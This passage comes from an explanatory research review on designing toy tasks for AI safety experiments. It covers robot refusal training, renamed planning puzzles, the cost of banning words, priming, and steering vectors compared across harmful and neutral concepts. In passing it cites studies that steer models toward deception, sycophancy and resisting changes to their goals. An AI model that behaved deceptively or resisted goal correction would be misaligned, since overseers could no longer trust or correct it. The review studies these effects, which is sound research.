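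The researchers then added an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot received an unsafe instruction, began to move and returned to a resting position. After this training, π0 completed 0.4% of the unsafe tasks and 47.4% of the safe ones on the real arm. In simulation, most of the remaining failures were in pairs where the safe and unsafe versions looked and sounded alike, and few involved obvious hazards such as the socket. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the robots had partly learned what the unsafe examples looked like, without fully learning what made them unsafe.

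A model can also fail to refuse because it doesn't recognise the danger. Chen and colleagues asked a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, whether the same scenes and instructions were safe. It identified every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but none of the hazards to property. Models of this general type can therefore have knowledge of many of these dangers. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on movements suppresses this knowledge or leaves it unused, but testing a different model can't establish whether π0 had that knowledge.

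These results fit the idea that harmful content matters mainly when training has linked it to a response. They do not show whether harm makes that link easier to learn. Testing that would require training the same robot to refuse an arbitrary category, such as anything involving a blue object, and seeing whether it needed more demonstrations. Language-model researchers have done something related with fine-tuning data, keeping the examples and changing only their stated purpose.

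### Puzzles with the names changed

Planning puzzles show how wording affects ability when willingness is not in doubt. In Blocksworld, the solver rearranges blocks using four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. Researchers can replace these names with unrelated words without changing the rules. "Pick up" might become "attack", with the prompt explaining exactly when an attack is allowed and what it changes. The solution then has the same steps in the same order under different names.

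Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, gave 300 of these puzzles to QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 96% with the normal names. Across many sets of replacement names, its accuracy in the main experiments ranged from 5% to 47%, excluding one set of random strings that it recognised. Chance would move a score on 300 puzzles by a few points, so it can't explain that range. An experimenter who had tried only one set could have concluded that renaming nearly destroys the model's ability or that it roughly halves it, depending on the set.

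The set of violent names, "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast", gave an accuracy of 0.33, which was better than most. The worst of the main sets used gardening words: "plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune". An additional set renamed "pick up" as "release" and "put down" as "grasp", nearly the opposite of what the actions do, and gave 0.07. Made-up words such as "flixate" and "grample" gave 0.29. The mystical-sounding "illuminate", "silence", "distill" and "divest" gave 0.47.

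Kharlapenko and colleagues think that names are most damaging when they fit together into a story of their own. Gardening words suggest that planting comes before harvesting and that pruning is done to something already growing, but none of this is true of the blocks. The model has to keep setting these expectations aside through thousands of words of reasoning. Consistent with this, adding random noise to the model's early processing of the renamed words slightly improved its accuracy, apparently by weakening the words' usual meanings. One exception was a set of cooking words that also formed a coherent story, on which the model scored 0.27, about the same as on nonsense.

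Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, compared different kinds of names more systematically. They used 35 games with rules written in a formal language, and asked four models to work out the position after five rounds of moves. They replaced the names in the rules with random strings, numbered placeholders such as "term1", or ordinary words like "chair" and "forest". The table gives the share of positions each model got exactly right.

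| Model | Original names | Random strings | Numbered placeholders | Unrelated ordinary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Ordinary words were the hardest for all four models. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that the words' real-world meanings conflicted with the rules and confused the models. Random strings have no such meanings. They are also easy to tell apart, whereas "term17" and "term71" are easy to mix up, so even meaningless names have properties that affect the result.

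The clearest evidence about misleading names comes from a test using computer programs. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a short program, along with formal rules for what each symbol does, and asked for the final values of the variables. In one version, they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that a plus sign meant subtraction. In another, they replaced the symbols with letters from a rarely used ancient script. Both versions require the model to follow the supplied rules, but only the first version's rules conflict with meanings the model has already learned.

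With one of the two notations for the rules, ten of the eleven models found swapped symbols harder than unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 100% to 41% with swapped symbols and to 84% with unfamiliar ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, scoring 97% with swapped symbols and 94% with unfamiliar ones. But on much larger, automatically generated programs, Gemini fell from 69% to 26% with swapped symbols and to 49% with unfamiliar ones. So a strong model can override a symbol's old meaning when the task is easy but still be misled by it when the task is hard. An effect of content might therefore not show up in a toy task that is too easy for the model.

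### Newer models and recognised puzzles

Better models' performance drops less when the names in a task change. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models on 360 new planning tasks from eight families, including Blocksworld, delivery problems and a game about pushing boxes. They then replaced every name with a random string. Conventional planning programs don't use the meanings of names, so the two versions are equally hard for them.

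GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the standard tasks and none of the renamed ones. GPT-5 solved 205 standard tasks and 152 renamed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and 231, a loss of about 6%. Newer models did not always lose less, since Gemini 3 Pro lost 13% and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 12%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did far more reasoning on the renamed tasks, and sometimes reached its limit of about 65,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). This extra reasoning made up for the missing meanings, so the model's score alone does not reflect most of the effect of renaming. Experimenters who compare two versions of a toy task should therefore record how much reasoning each one took, or set the same reasoning limit for both.

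Kharlapenko and colleagues offer a partial explanation of how the extra reasoning helps. As QwQ-32B worked through a renamed puzzle, its internal representations of the same action under different names became more alike. For example, the representations of "attack" and "plant" started far apart but moved closer together, because each word meant "pick up" in its puzzle. Putting representations from later in the reasoning into its early stages raised accuracy modestly, which suggests that the change helps the model solve the puzzle.

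A model can also cope with new names by recognising a puzzle it has seen before. QwQ-32B scored 0.65 on the set of random strings, higher than on any other renamed version, because, as its written reasoning showed, it had identified the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the strings back into the usual actions. It used only about 2,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for most other sets. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that a version of the renamed puzzle was in the model's training data, and they left this set out of their analysis of representations.

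When a model recognizes the disguised task, it regains the earlier knowledge that the new names were meant to remove, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the names. A small gap between the versions might then mean either that content does not matter or that the disguise failed. For QwQ-32B, the nonsense words are a fairer test of the effect of meaningless names, and its score on them was less than half as high.

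Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised four of the eight families despite the random strings. For instance, it could tell from the structure of the rules that a task was about pushing boxes. But recognition doesn't seem to explain its strong results. With the random strings, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the four families it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it did not. The researchers could check whether it recognised a family because they could read its reasoning. If a model's reasoning is hidden, experimenters could at least ask it afterwards whether the puzzle reminded it of anything.

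Renaming works for these puzzles because the names are only labels and the rules contain everything a solver needs. Redwood's injury task has no such labels. A researcher could call injuries "blickets" and define a blicket as physical damage to a living creature, but any capable model would recognise the concept from the definition, and the stories would still describe swords and wounds. The injury task therefore needs a control that forbids a different event, such as sitting down. The choice of event could matter a lot, since QwQ-32B's accuracy differed by more than 40 points between the gardening and mystical names, which were equally harmless. Experimenters would need to try several neutral events to learn how much results vary among them, and could attribute an injury result to violence only if it fell outside that range.

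## Banning words the model is more or less likely to say

A model may break a rule about injuries more often than a rule about sitting down only because it writes about injuries more often. Alex Ray's conjecture about hard and easy bans is based on this difference in prior probability. To isolate the effect of this difference, researchers need to measure how likely the model is to use each of many words before banning them. It helps to first work out, in principle, how much a ban has to change a model.

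### The smallest change that removes a word

Suppose a model completes "The weather today is" with "bad" 10% of the time and "fine" 45% of the time, and someone bans "bad". The least disruptive fix is to scale up the probabilities of all the other endings in proportion until they add up to 100%, which raises "fine" to 50%.

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, treat this rescaled distribution as the ideal for any strict ban. They measure closeness by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The reasoning goes as follows:

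1. Let P(y) be the probability that the original model gives to an output y, and let p be the total probability of all the forbidden outputs.
2. Let Q be any distribution that never produces a forbidden output. Its relative entropy from the original is D(Q‖P), the sum over allowed outputs of Q(y) × ln[Q(y)/P(y)].
3. Let G be the rescaled original, so that G(y) = P(y)/(1 − p) for every allowed output. This is the original model conditioned on not producing anything forbidden.
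4. Replace P(y) with (1 − p) × G(y) in step 2. The logarithm splits into two parts, giving D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖G) − ln(1 − p).
5. D(Q‖G) is never negative, and it is zero only when Q and G are the same. The closest permitted distribution is therefore G, and its cost is −ln(1 − p).

If a model produces a banned output with probability p, the penalty for banning it is −ln(1 − p). The penalty is 0.105 when p is 0.1 and 2.303 when p is 0.9, about 22 times as much. It is also the natural logarithm of the average number of attempts a system needs if it keeps generating outputs until one is allowed. That average is about 1.1 when p is 0.1 and 10 when p is 0.9.

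Redwood's labellers found injuries in 2.4% of ordinary completions, so removing them would require a change of about 0.024 by this measure. The Purple Problem models used the banned word in 85% to 89% of their answers, so removing it would require a change of 1.9 to 2.2. That is roughly 80 to 90 times as large, although the comparison is loose because Redwood's rate is per sentence and the Purple Problem's is per answer.

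The formula assumes that someone can tell exactly which outputs are forbidden. Redwood's filter could not identify them exactly, so it was set cautiously and rejected more than half of the generator's sentences. The formula gives 0.69 for rejecting half of all outputs, nearly 30 times its value for removing only the injuries. Banning a rare concept can therefore require a large change to the model's outputs if the concept is hard to recognise.

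The formula also gives no way to find weights that produce the ideal distribution. One shortcut is to delete the banned word from the model's options whenever it comes up. In an invented example, half of a model's sentences begin with "not", and the banned word, "bad", comes next in 90% of those. In the ideal distribution, only about 9% of sentences begin with "not", because most of the original ones led to the banned word. With the shortcut, half of them still do, and they continue in ways that were unlikely under the original model. The KL divergence from the original model is therefore 1.15 nats instead of 0.60. Fine-tuning has a different drawback because it never brings a probability to exactly zero. Kim, Thonet and colleagues also prove, assuming the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP, that for some combinations of model and rule, no efficient model that writes one token at a time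 can match the ideal distribution.

Having to change a model's outputs a lot doesn't necessarily make training difficult, as the purple models' perfect record on ordinary questions shows. We can only learn by experiment how hard it is to get a given model to make the change.

### Banning the obvious answer

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, ran such an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. Rana assembled 2,500 prompts, each with one natural one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". They included idioms, facts, common-sense questions and surreal scenes. The model answered each prompt in one word, with and without an instruction that named the expected answer and banned it.

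Rana defines semantic pressure, or P0, as the probability that the model's first word is the target when there is no ban. P0 includes the probabilities of different ways of writing the word, such as with and without a capital letter, but excludes longer words such as "Parisian". Rana chose prompts to cover the whole range of pressure, then sampled 16 answers to each under the ban, for a total of 40,000.

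The model broke the ban in 5% of answers when P0 was below 0.2. The rate rose to 14%, 21% and 22% in the next three bands, and to 44% when P0 was 0.8 or more. Rana summarised the trend with a fitted curve:

violation rate = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0)

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x), a function that turns any number into a probability. When P0 is 0.1, the number in brackets is −2.674 and the predicted violation rate is about 6%. When P0 is nine times as high, at 0.9, the number is −0.466 and the predicted rate is about 39%, or six times as high.

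This supports the view that likely words are harder to ban, but pressure predicts averages far better than it predicts individual prompts. Rana also recorded the model's most likely answer to each prompt under the ban. Among the 903 prompts with a pressure of at least 0.8, 438 of these answers contained the forbidden word and 465 did not. Pressure was nearly the same for all these prompts, so something else must have determined whether the answer contained the word.

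The task may also exaggerate the effect of pressure. A word has high pressure here when it is the only good answer, so banning it leaves the model no correct answer. But a story in which a character is likely to be stabbed may be just as good if the character leaves the room instead. A model might therefore avoid a likely event in fiction more easily than an equally likely answer to a factual question.

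### Why some of the bans failed

Rana measured suppression as the amount by which the ban lowered the forbidden word's probability. For prompts with the highest pressure, the average drop was 0.90 where the ban succeeded and 0.19 where it failed. Across all prompts, suppression was 0.63 lower in failures than in successes from the same band. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the forbidden word remains likely enough to be the model's top choice.

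The successes and failures diverged late in the model's processing. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and Rana estimated which word the model would have chosen if it had stopped after each one. The target's probability stayed near zero for the first 22 layers, with or without the ban. For high-pressure prompts without the ban, it then rose to more than 0.9 by the last layer in both groups. With the ban, it ended at 0.22 in the successes and 0.86 in the failures.

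Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from elsewhere in the prompt, and a feed-forward network, which processes the result. At the last layer, the feed-forward network pushed towards the forbidden word in both groups, but more strongly in the failures. Attention pushed against it, and did so more weakly in the failures.

To test whether these layers caused the difference, Rana took activations from the run without the ban and substituted them into the run with it, one layer at a time. Substitutions in the first 18 layers had almost no effect. In the later layers, they raised the target's probability in the successes and lowered it in the failures. Substituting the final layer's activations is bound to restore the answer the model gives without a ban, so the lack of an effect in the earlier layers is more informative. However, Rana changed activations only at the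 position where the answer begins, and the early layers may carry the instruction at other positions.

The model can process a ban and still fail to apply it strongly enough at the end. This account doesn't depend on what the word means, but Rana did not test that directly. Rana grouped the prompts by type, such as idioms and facts, and not by subject, so the results don't show whether violent words are harder to suppress than harmless words the model is equally likely to say without a ban.

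### Whether naming a word makes it more likely

An instruction not to say "Paris" puts "Paris" in the prompt. Psychologists have found that people told not to think of a white bear may think of it more. Several researchers have looked for a similar effect, often called priming, in language models.

Merely mentioning a word makes a model more likely to use it. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that placing a single random word before an unrelated question raised the probability that the model would answer with that word. Words in the prompt often became 10 to 100 times more likely, but they started from probabilities of about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Even a hundredfold increase raises a probability of 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 1,000.

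In Rana's experiment, the ban raised the target's probability in about 16% of prompts (27% of failures and 13% of successes). The increases mattered most for unlikely words. Of the 1,004 prompts with a pressure below 0.2, 62 were failures, and in these the ban raised the target's probability by an average of 0.41. Some rise was almost inevitable, because a failure required an unlikely word to become the top choice. In the other 942 prompts, the ban lowered the probability by an average of 0.02. The two effects nearly cancel out, so on average the ban left unlikely words about as likely as before.

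Priming cannot explain most of the failures, though, because the ban did not raise the forbidden word's probability in 73% of them. Rana also found that the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this attention pattern is not evidence of priming.

The instruction both names the word and forbids it, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of naming it from the effect of forbidding it. A researcher could compare it with a prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it, or with a ban that describes the word without naming it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) tested the second approach with 17 concepts, including violence, self-harm and white bears. Without any instruction, Llama-3.1-8B named the concept in 10% of its answers. Bans that named the concept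 and bans that only described it both reduced this to zero, so the result cannot show whether avoiding the name helped.

Some reports of a rebound are weaker than they seem. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models and found a rebound in most. Its main measure compares the forbidden word's probability soon after the ban with its probability after a long stretch of other text, rather than with its probability without a ban. The word may have been more likely simply because the prompt had mentioned it recently. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest models tested, showed little or no rebound.

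A concept can also be active inside a model without appearing in its answer. Ramnauth and Scassellati could still detect the banned concept in the model's activations, though less strongly than when they had asked the model to mention it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related test on Anthropic's Claude models, which had to write out a sentence without thinking about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Most of the models still represented the word more strongly than chance. In newer models such as Opus 4.1, the signal faded by the final layer, so it had little effect on the output.

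It is unclear whether larger models are less prone to priming. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared older models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The boost from a false statement in the prompt fell by about three-quarters from the smallest model to the largest, but the boost from a random word more than doubled. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) studied whole sentences in mostly newer models. Larger models were generally less likely to repeat a sentence from the prompt, but slightly more likely to repeat a false statement. Neither study included a ban, so their results concern only the effect of mentioning something.

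### Other models and whole topics

Nobody seems to have repeated Rana's pressure curve on a larger model, but two other studies report how often models produced forbidden content before and after a ban.

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) used 194 cards from the Italian version of Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using five related ones. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbots that were told to avoid a subject, such as one of two competing brands, in conversations designed to lead towards it. GPT-4 judged whether each answer mentioned the subject, even indirectly.

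| Task and model | Broke the rule without a ban | Broke the rule with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, Gemma 3 4B | 66% | 9% |
| Taboo, gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 75% | 28% |
| Taboo, gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | 66% to 75% | 3% |
| Avoiding a subject, OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| Avoiding a subject, Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| Avoiding a subject, GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The Taboo models started with much higher rates, yet most finished with lower ones. The two studies used different models and rules, so this doesn't contradict Rana, but it shows that prior probability can matter less than other differences. The three chatbots in the second study all started at 33%, so their results under the ban must have differed for some other reason, such as their ability to follow instructions. Reasoning before answering also made a large difference in Taboo, and Rana's model had to answer immediately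 in one word.

Castricato and colleagues then trained OpenHermes-7B on pairs of answers, one mentioning the unwanted subject and one rewritten to avoid it. The model's rate of mentioning the subject fell to 17% with the ban but remained at 34% without it, so the model had learned to avoid a subject only when told to. Ray expected this kind of conditional rule to be easier, but the researchers did not compare it with training the model to avoid a subject everywhere.

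A more recent case involved a far more capable model and a harmless word. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company's models began to overuse "goblin" in metaphors. OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about creatures while training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest. The habit also spread to responses without that personality.

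When GPT-5.5 showed the same habit in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company added an instruction against it. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the instruction also banned mentions of gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI has not published how often the model mentioned goblins before and after the ban, so it is unclear how well the instruction worked. But the case shows that a word's prior probability can come from later training as well as pretraining, and that an apparently neutral word can be unusually likely in a particular model.

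### Comparing violence with something rarer

Suppose a researcher bans injuries in one set of stories and lighthouses in another. Banning injuries cuts the share of stories that mention them from 20% to 2%, while banning lighthouses leaves their share at 0.5%. Someone who saw only the rates under the ban, 2% and 0.5%, might conclude that violence is harder to suppress. A comparison of toy tasks therefore needs the rate before the ban as well as after it, measured on the same model and prompts.

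Setting injury stories in quiet scenes and lighthouse stories on rocky coasts could make the two concepts about equally likely on average, but their violation rates could still differ. One concept might have a 10% chance of appearing in every story, while another is certain to appear in one story in ten and never appears in the rest. Both average 10%, but Rana's curve predicts violation rates of about 6% for the first and 9% for the second. These figures are only illustrative, since the curve comes from one small model giving one-word answers. Injuries may well be closer to the second pattern, concentrated in fight scenes.

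The researcher should also check that the stories for each concept have equally good ways to continue without it. If a gap remains after all this matching, prior probability is a poor explanation for it. But prompts of equal pressure gave very different results in Rana's experiment, so the gap could easily reflect the particular prompts chosen unless the researcher uses many prompts for each concept.

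## Steering: why some concepts respond and others do not

Steering tests how a model represents a concept more directly than a prompt that bans the concept, because a ban also depends on the model following instructions. Researchers add a vector to the model's activations while it runs and see whether its behaviour changes. Steering changes behaviour a lot for some concepts and hardly at all for others. For toy tasks, the question is whether harmful meaning affects how well steering works, or whether the differences come from how models happen to encode each concept.

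### How to make a steering vector

The usual method compares a model's activations on pairs of texts that differ in whether they show the target behaviour. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, followed these steps:

1. Take a multiple-choice question x with one answer that matches the behaviour, y⁺, and one that does not, y⁻. Label the answers A and B in random order.
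2. Run the model on the question with each answer attached. At one chosen layer, record the activations at the position of the answer, a(x, y⁺) and a(x, y⁻).
3. Subtract one from the other, and average the differences over N questions: v = (1/N) × Σ [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)].
4. When the model answers a new question, add λ × v to its activations at the same layer. The number λ sets the strength, and a negative λ pushes the model away from the behaviour.

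Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of thousands, where the first tracks the behaviour and the second tracks the answer's letter. In one question the matching answer is A, and the activations are (6, 4) for the matching answer and (2, 1) for the other, a difference of (4, 3). In another question the matching answer is B, and the activations are (5, 1) and (1, 4), a difference of (4, −3). The average difference is (4, 0), so the letter has cancelled out. Steering with λ at 0.5 adds half of this average, which changes an activation of (3, 2) to (5, 2). The behaviour number increases and the letter number stays the same.

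### Behaviours that moved the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets, most of them about personality traits and opinions a model might express. For each dataset, they measured how strongly the model preferred the matching answer at seven values of λ, from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the results, and called its slope steerability. A slope near zero means the vector has little effect, and a negative slope means it has the opposite of the intended effect.

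Many behaviours had a typical slope near zero. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. An average can hide this, because a vector that works well on 55% of questions and backfires mildly on the rest still looks useful overall.

Part of the variation came from the letter or word used for the answer rather than from the behaviour. In a dataset about whether an AI accepts changes to its goals, steering worked better when the answer showing the behaviour was B. In one about whether a model knows that it is a language model, it worked better when that answer was A. Models were also generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than towards "No". These biases remained even though the researchers had balanced the letters and words in the training examples. Balancing removes the letter from the average vector, as in the example above, but it does not make the model equally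 responsive to that vector whichever letter marks the behaviour.

This artefact is easy to mistake for an effect of content. Suppose a researcher steers a model towards violence using questions where the violent answer is usually "No", and towards sport using questions where the sporting answer is usually "Yes". Sport might then seem easier to steer only because of the answer format. Reporting the results separately for each answer letter and word would reveal the problem.

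The datasets that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean exactly the same order). Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. However, each dataset combines a concept with particular questions and a format, and these were the same for both models. Badly written questions would therefore make a concept look hard to steer in both.

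### Whether the examples agree on a direction

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause inside the model, using Llama-2-7b-Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, and on 3% to 50% of them depending on the dataset. They also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, which often produced quite different vectors for the same behaviour. No type of prompt was clearly better than the others, so prompt style is a poor explanation for the gaps between behaviours.

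Directional agreement was a better predictor of how well steering worked. It is the average cosine similarity between each question's difference and the final vector, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. In the two-number example, both differences have a similarity of 0.8 to the average. If the model encoded the behaviour more weakly, the differences might be (1, 3) and (1, −3). Averaging would still cancel the letter, leaving (1, 0), but the similarity would be only 0.32 because each difference would mostly reflect the letter. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering moved the answer the wrong way.

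Separation between positive and negative examples also predicted success. In a master's thesis on the same experiments, Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measures it by placing every activation on the line that joins the averages of the two groups and calculating:

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √[½ (variance⁺ + variance⁻)]

If the averages are 4 units apart and each group has a standard deviation of 1, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviations are 4 instead, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap a lot. Braun argues that steering becomes unreliable when no single direction approximates well how the model encodes the behaviour.

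Neither measure depends on what the behaviour is about, so a rule about injuries and a rule about hats could in principle score the same. But the correlation doesn't explain why a model represents one concept with a consistent direction and another with a scattered one. The evidence also comes from a single small model answering multiple-choice questions.

### Personality traits, public figures and capital letters

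In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared 50 behaviours in five categories, using open-ended answers from Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the intended behaviour. They also tried telling the model to behave as intended.

| Category | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
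| Misalignment | Deception, sycophancy, hallucination | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results in the fifth category, style and format, varied widely. Steering could add double spacing but often did worse than prompting at producing capital letters. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a general disposition but not supply the knowledge needed to imitate Marie Curie.

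The ranking of concepts by how well they respond to steering may not be stable. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, personas and style cues reached the highest peak scores, while personality traits and misalignment peaked lower. They steered only at layer 15, which may suit some behaviours better than others. Steering also reduced the average coherence score to 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting, so an answer could score highly for neuroticism while making little sense.

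They found no relationship between steering success and the size of the gap between positive and negative activations (r = −0.045). This doesn't necessarily contradict Braun, because d′ divides the gap by the spread within each group. Two groups can be far apart on average and still overlap if both are widely scattered.

The weak results for capital letters are consistent with those of a much larger benchmark. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered answers covering 150 concepts, using three models with up to about 3 billion parameters. A third of the concepts were surface features such as emojis or uppercase text, a third were behaviors such as asking a clarifying question, and a third were personas, topics and general styles. A steered answer counted as a success if it showed the concept and still responded coherently to the prompt.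 Success rates were 7% to 15% for surface features, depending on the model and method, and about 13% to 30% for the other two groups. All the rates are low partly because they include answers generated at steering strengths that were far too weak or too strong.

These results suggest that an arbitrary formatting rule such as "write in capitals" would be a poor control for a steering experiment on violence. If steering worked better on violence than on capitals, that could be because violence is a subject and capitals are a surface feature. A neutral subject such as cooking would be a closer match.

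### Predicting which concepts will respond

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a test that researchers can run before they steer anything. Like Rana, Billa looks at which token a model would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. The technique, called the logit lens, takes that layer's activations and applies the model's last step, which gives every possible token a score. Billa defines linear accessibility at a layer as the share of prompts for which this early choice is correct:

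A(layer) = prompts whose correct answer ranks first at that layer / all prompts

If 40 out of 100 prompts give the right answer at layer 20, linear accessibility at that layer is 0.4. A concept's peak is its highest linear accessibility at any layer.

Billa first compared five different tasks, including arithmetic, geography and analogies, and found almost no relationship between peak accessibility and steering success (a rank correlation of 0.18). The tasks differed in format and number of possible answers. Billa then built 25 concept pairs that shared the same structure: two one-word answers, similar numbers of prompts for both and consistent templates. On five models, the correlation across 23 or 24 of these pairs was between 0.86 and 0.91. Differences in structure had hidden the pattern, and they could do the same in any comparison of toy tasks.

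The table shows some of the results for Gemma-2-2B. The last column gives the largest increase in the probability of the target answer, where 0.1 is ten percentage points.

| Concept pair | Peak linear accessibility | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|
| he / she | 0.495 | 0.151 |
| Europe / Asia | 0.411 | 0.198 |
| metal / wood | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| even / odd | 0.265 | 0.006 |
| positive / negative | 0.131 | 0.019 |
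| heavy / light | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| dangerous / safe | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Steering had its largest effect on this model with the continent pair, nearly 20 percentage points, but changed the result for parity (even or odd) by less than one point. To find out why, Billa converted the steering vectors into token scores. The target continent ranked third among roughly 256,000 tokens, while the parity target ranked 15,198th. The model could often distinguish odd numbers from even ones at that stage, but the average difference between odd and even prompts did not point towards the word "odd", so adding that difference had little effect.

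Parity is therefore an exception to the predictor. Its accessibility is 0.265 in Billa's full list of results, and Billa elsewhere discusses it as one of two failures of the method. Billa's introduction gives the accessibility as 0.02, which would make parity an ordinary case of an inaccessible concept that does not respond to steering.

The high correlations also depend partly on concepts with almost no accessibility and almost no steering effect. Among concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, but it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 on the other three models. All the concept pairs also had one-word answers. No single word signals injury in a story, so this measure would need adapting before it could be used on Redwood's task.

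Billa's work also shows how a researcher can wrongly conclude that a concept cannot be steered by testing the wrong layer. A simple classifier could separate the target examples from the others with more than 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. When Billa tried to make the model say "Paris" where the answer was "London", steering worked at layer 22 but not at layer 13, the middle layer that researchers often choose by default. Information can be present at a layer in a form that the rest of the model does not turn into the intended word.

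### Whether common concepts steer better

If steering depends on representation, we also need to explain why models represent some concepts better than others. One possible reason is that those concepts appear more often in the pretraining data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, using facts such as which instrument a musician plays. They counted how often the two halves of each fact appeared together in the training text. They then checked whether a simple linear formula could map one half to the other well enough to change the model's answer, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar" for Miles Davis.

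Across 25 kinds of fact, the correlation between the counts and the success of these edits was 0.82. In OLMo-7B, the edits worked almost every time for kinds of fact whose halves had appeared together at least 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. If frequency affects steering in the same way, violence might be easy to steer because people write about it often, and an equally common harmless subject should be just as easy. But Merullo and colleagues studied only facts, and their edits differ from adding a steering vector.

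*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) tested another form of steering on a model that contains many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers steered the model by changing which experts it used. Religion and money responded strongly and law weakly, while medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time did not respond reliably. Frequency does not explain these differences. Concepts with rarer or more distinctive words were no easier to steer, and the words for religion were already more likely than those for most of the other subjects.

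Emotional concepts also differ in how well they respond to steering. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) steered saved copies of one model from different points in its training towards six emotions. Anger and fear became steerable earlier than sadness, surprise and disgust, which never responded as clearly. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, although the model could already express anger when prompted. The researchers used the same steering strength and number of layers for every emotion, so the weaker ones might have responded better with other settings.

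### Whether harmful concepts respond differently

The best concept-by-concept comparison is in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, where Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards 20 concepts. They argue that many apparent failures happen because researchers use the same layer and strength for everything, so they searched for good settings for each concept. They scored the results by averaging two ratings out of 100, one for how strongly the answer showed the concept and one for coherence. The table gives their best score for some of the concepts.

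| Concept | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 55.3 | 79.8 | 59.9 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 61.4 | 81.9 | 66.1 |
| Cooking | 79.4 | 89.0 | 78.1 |
| The sea | 74.4 | 90.8 | 83.5 |
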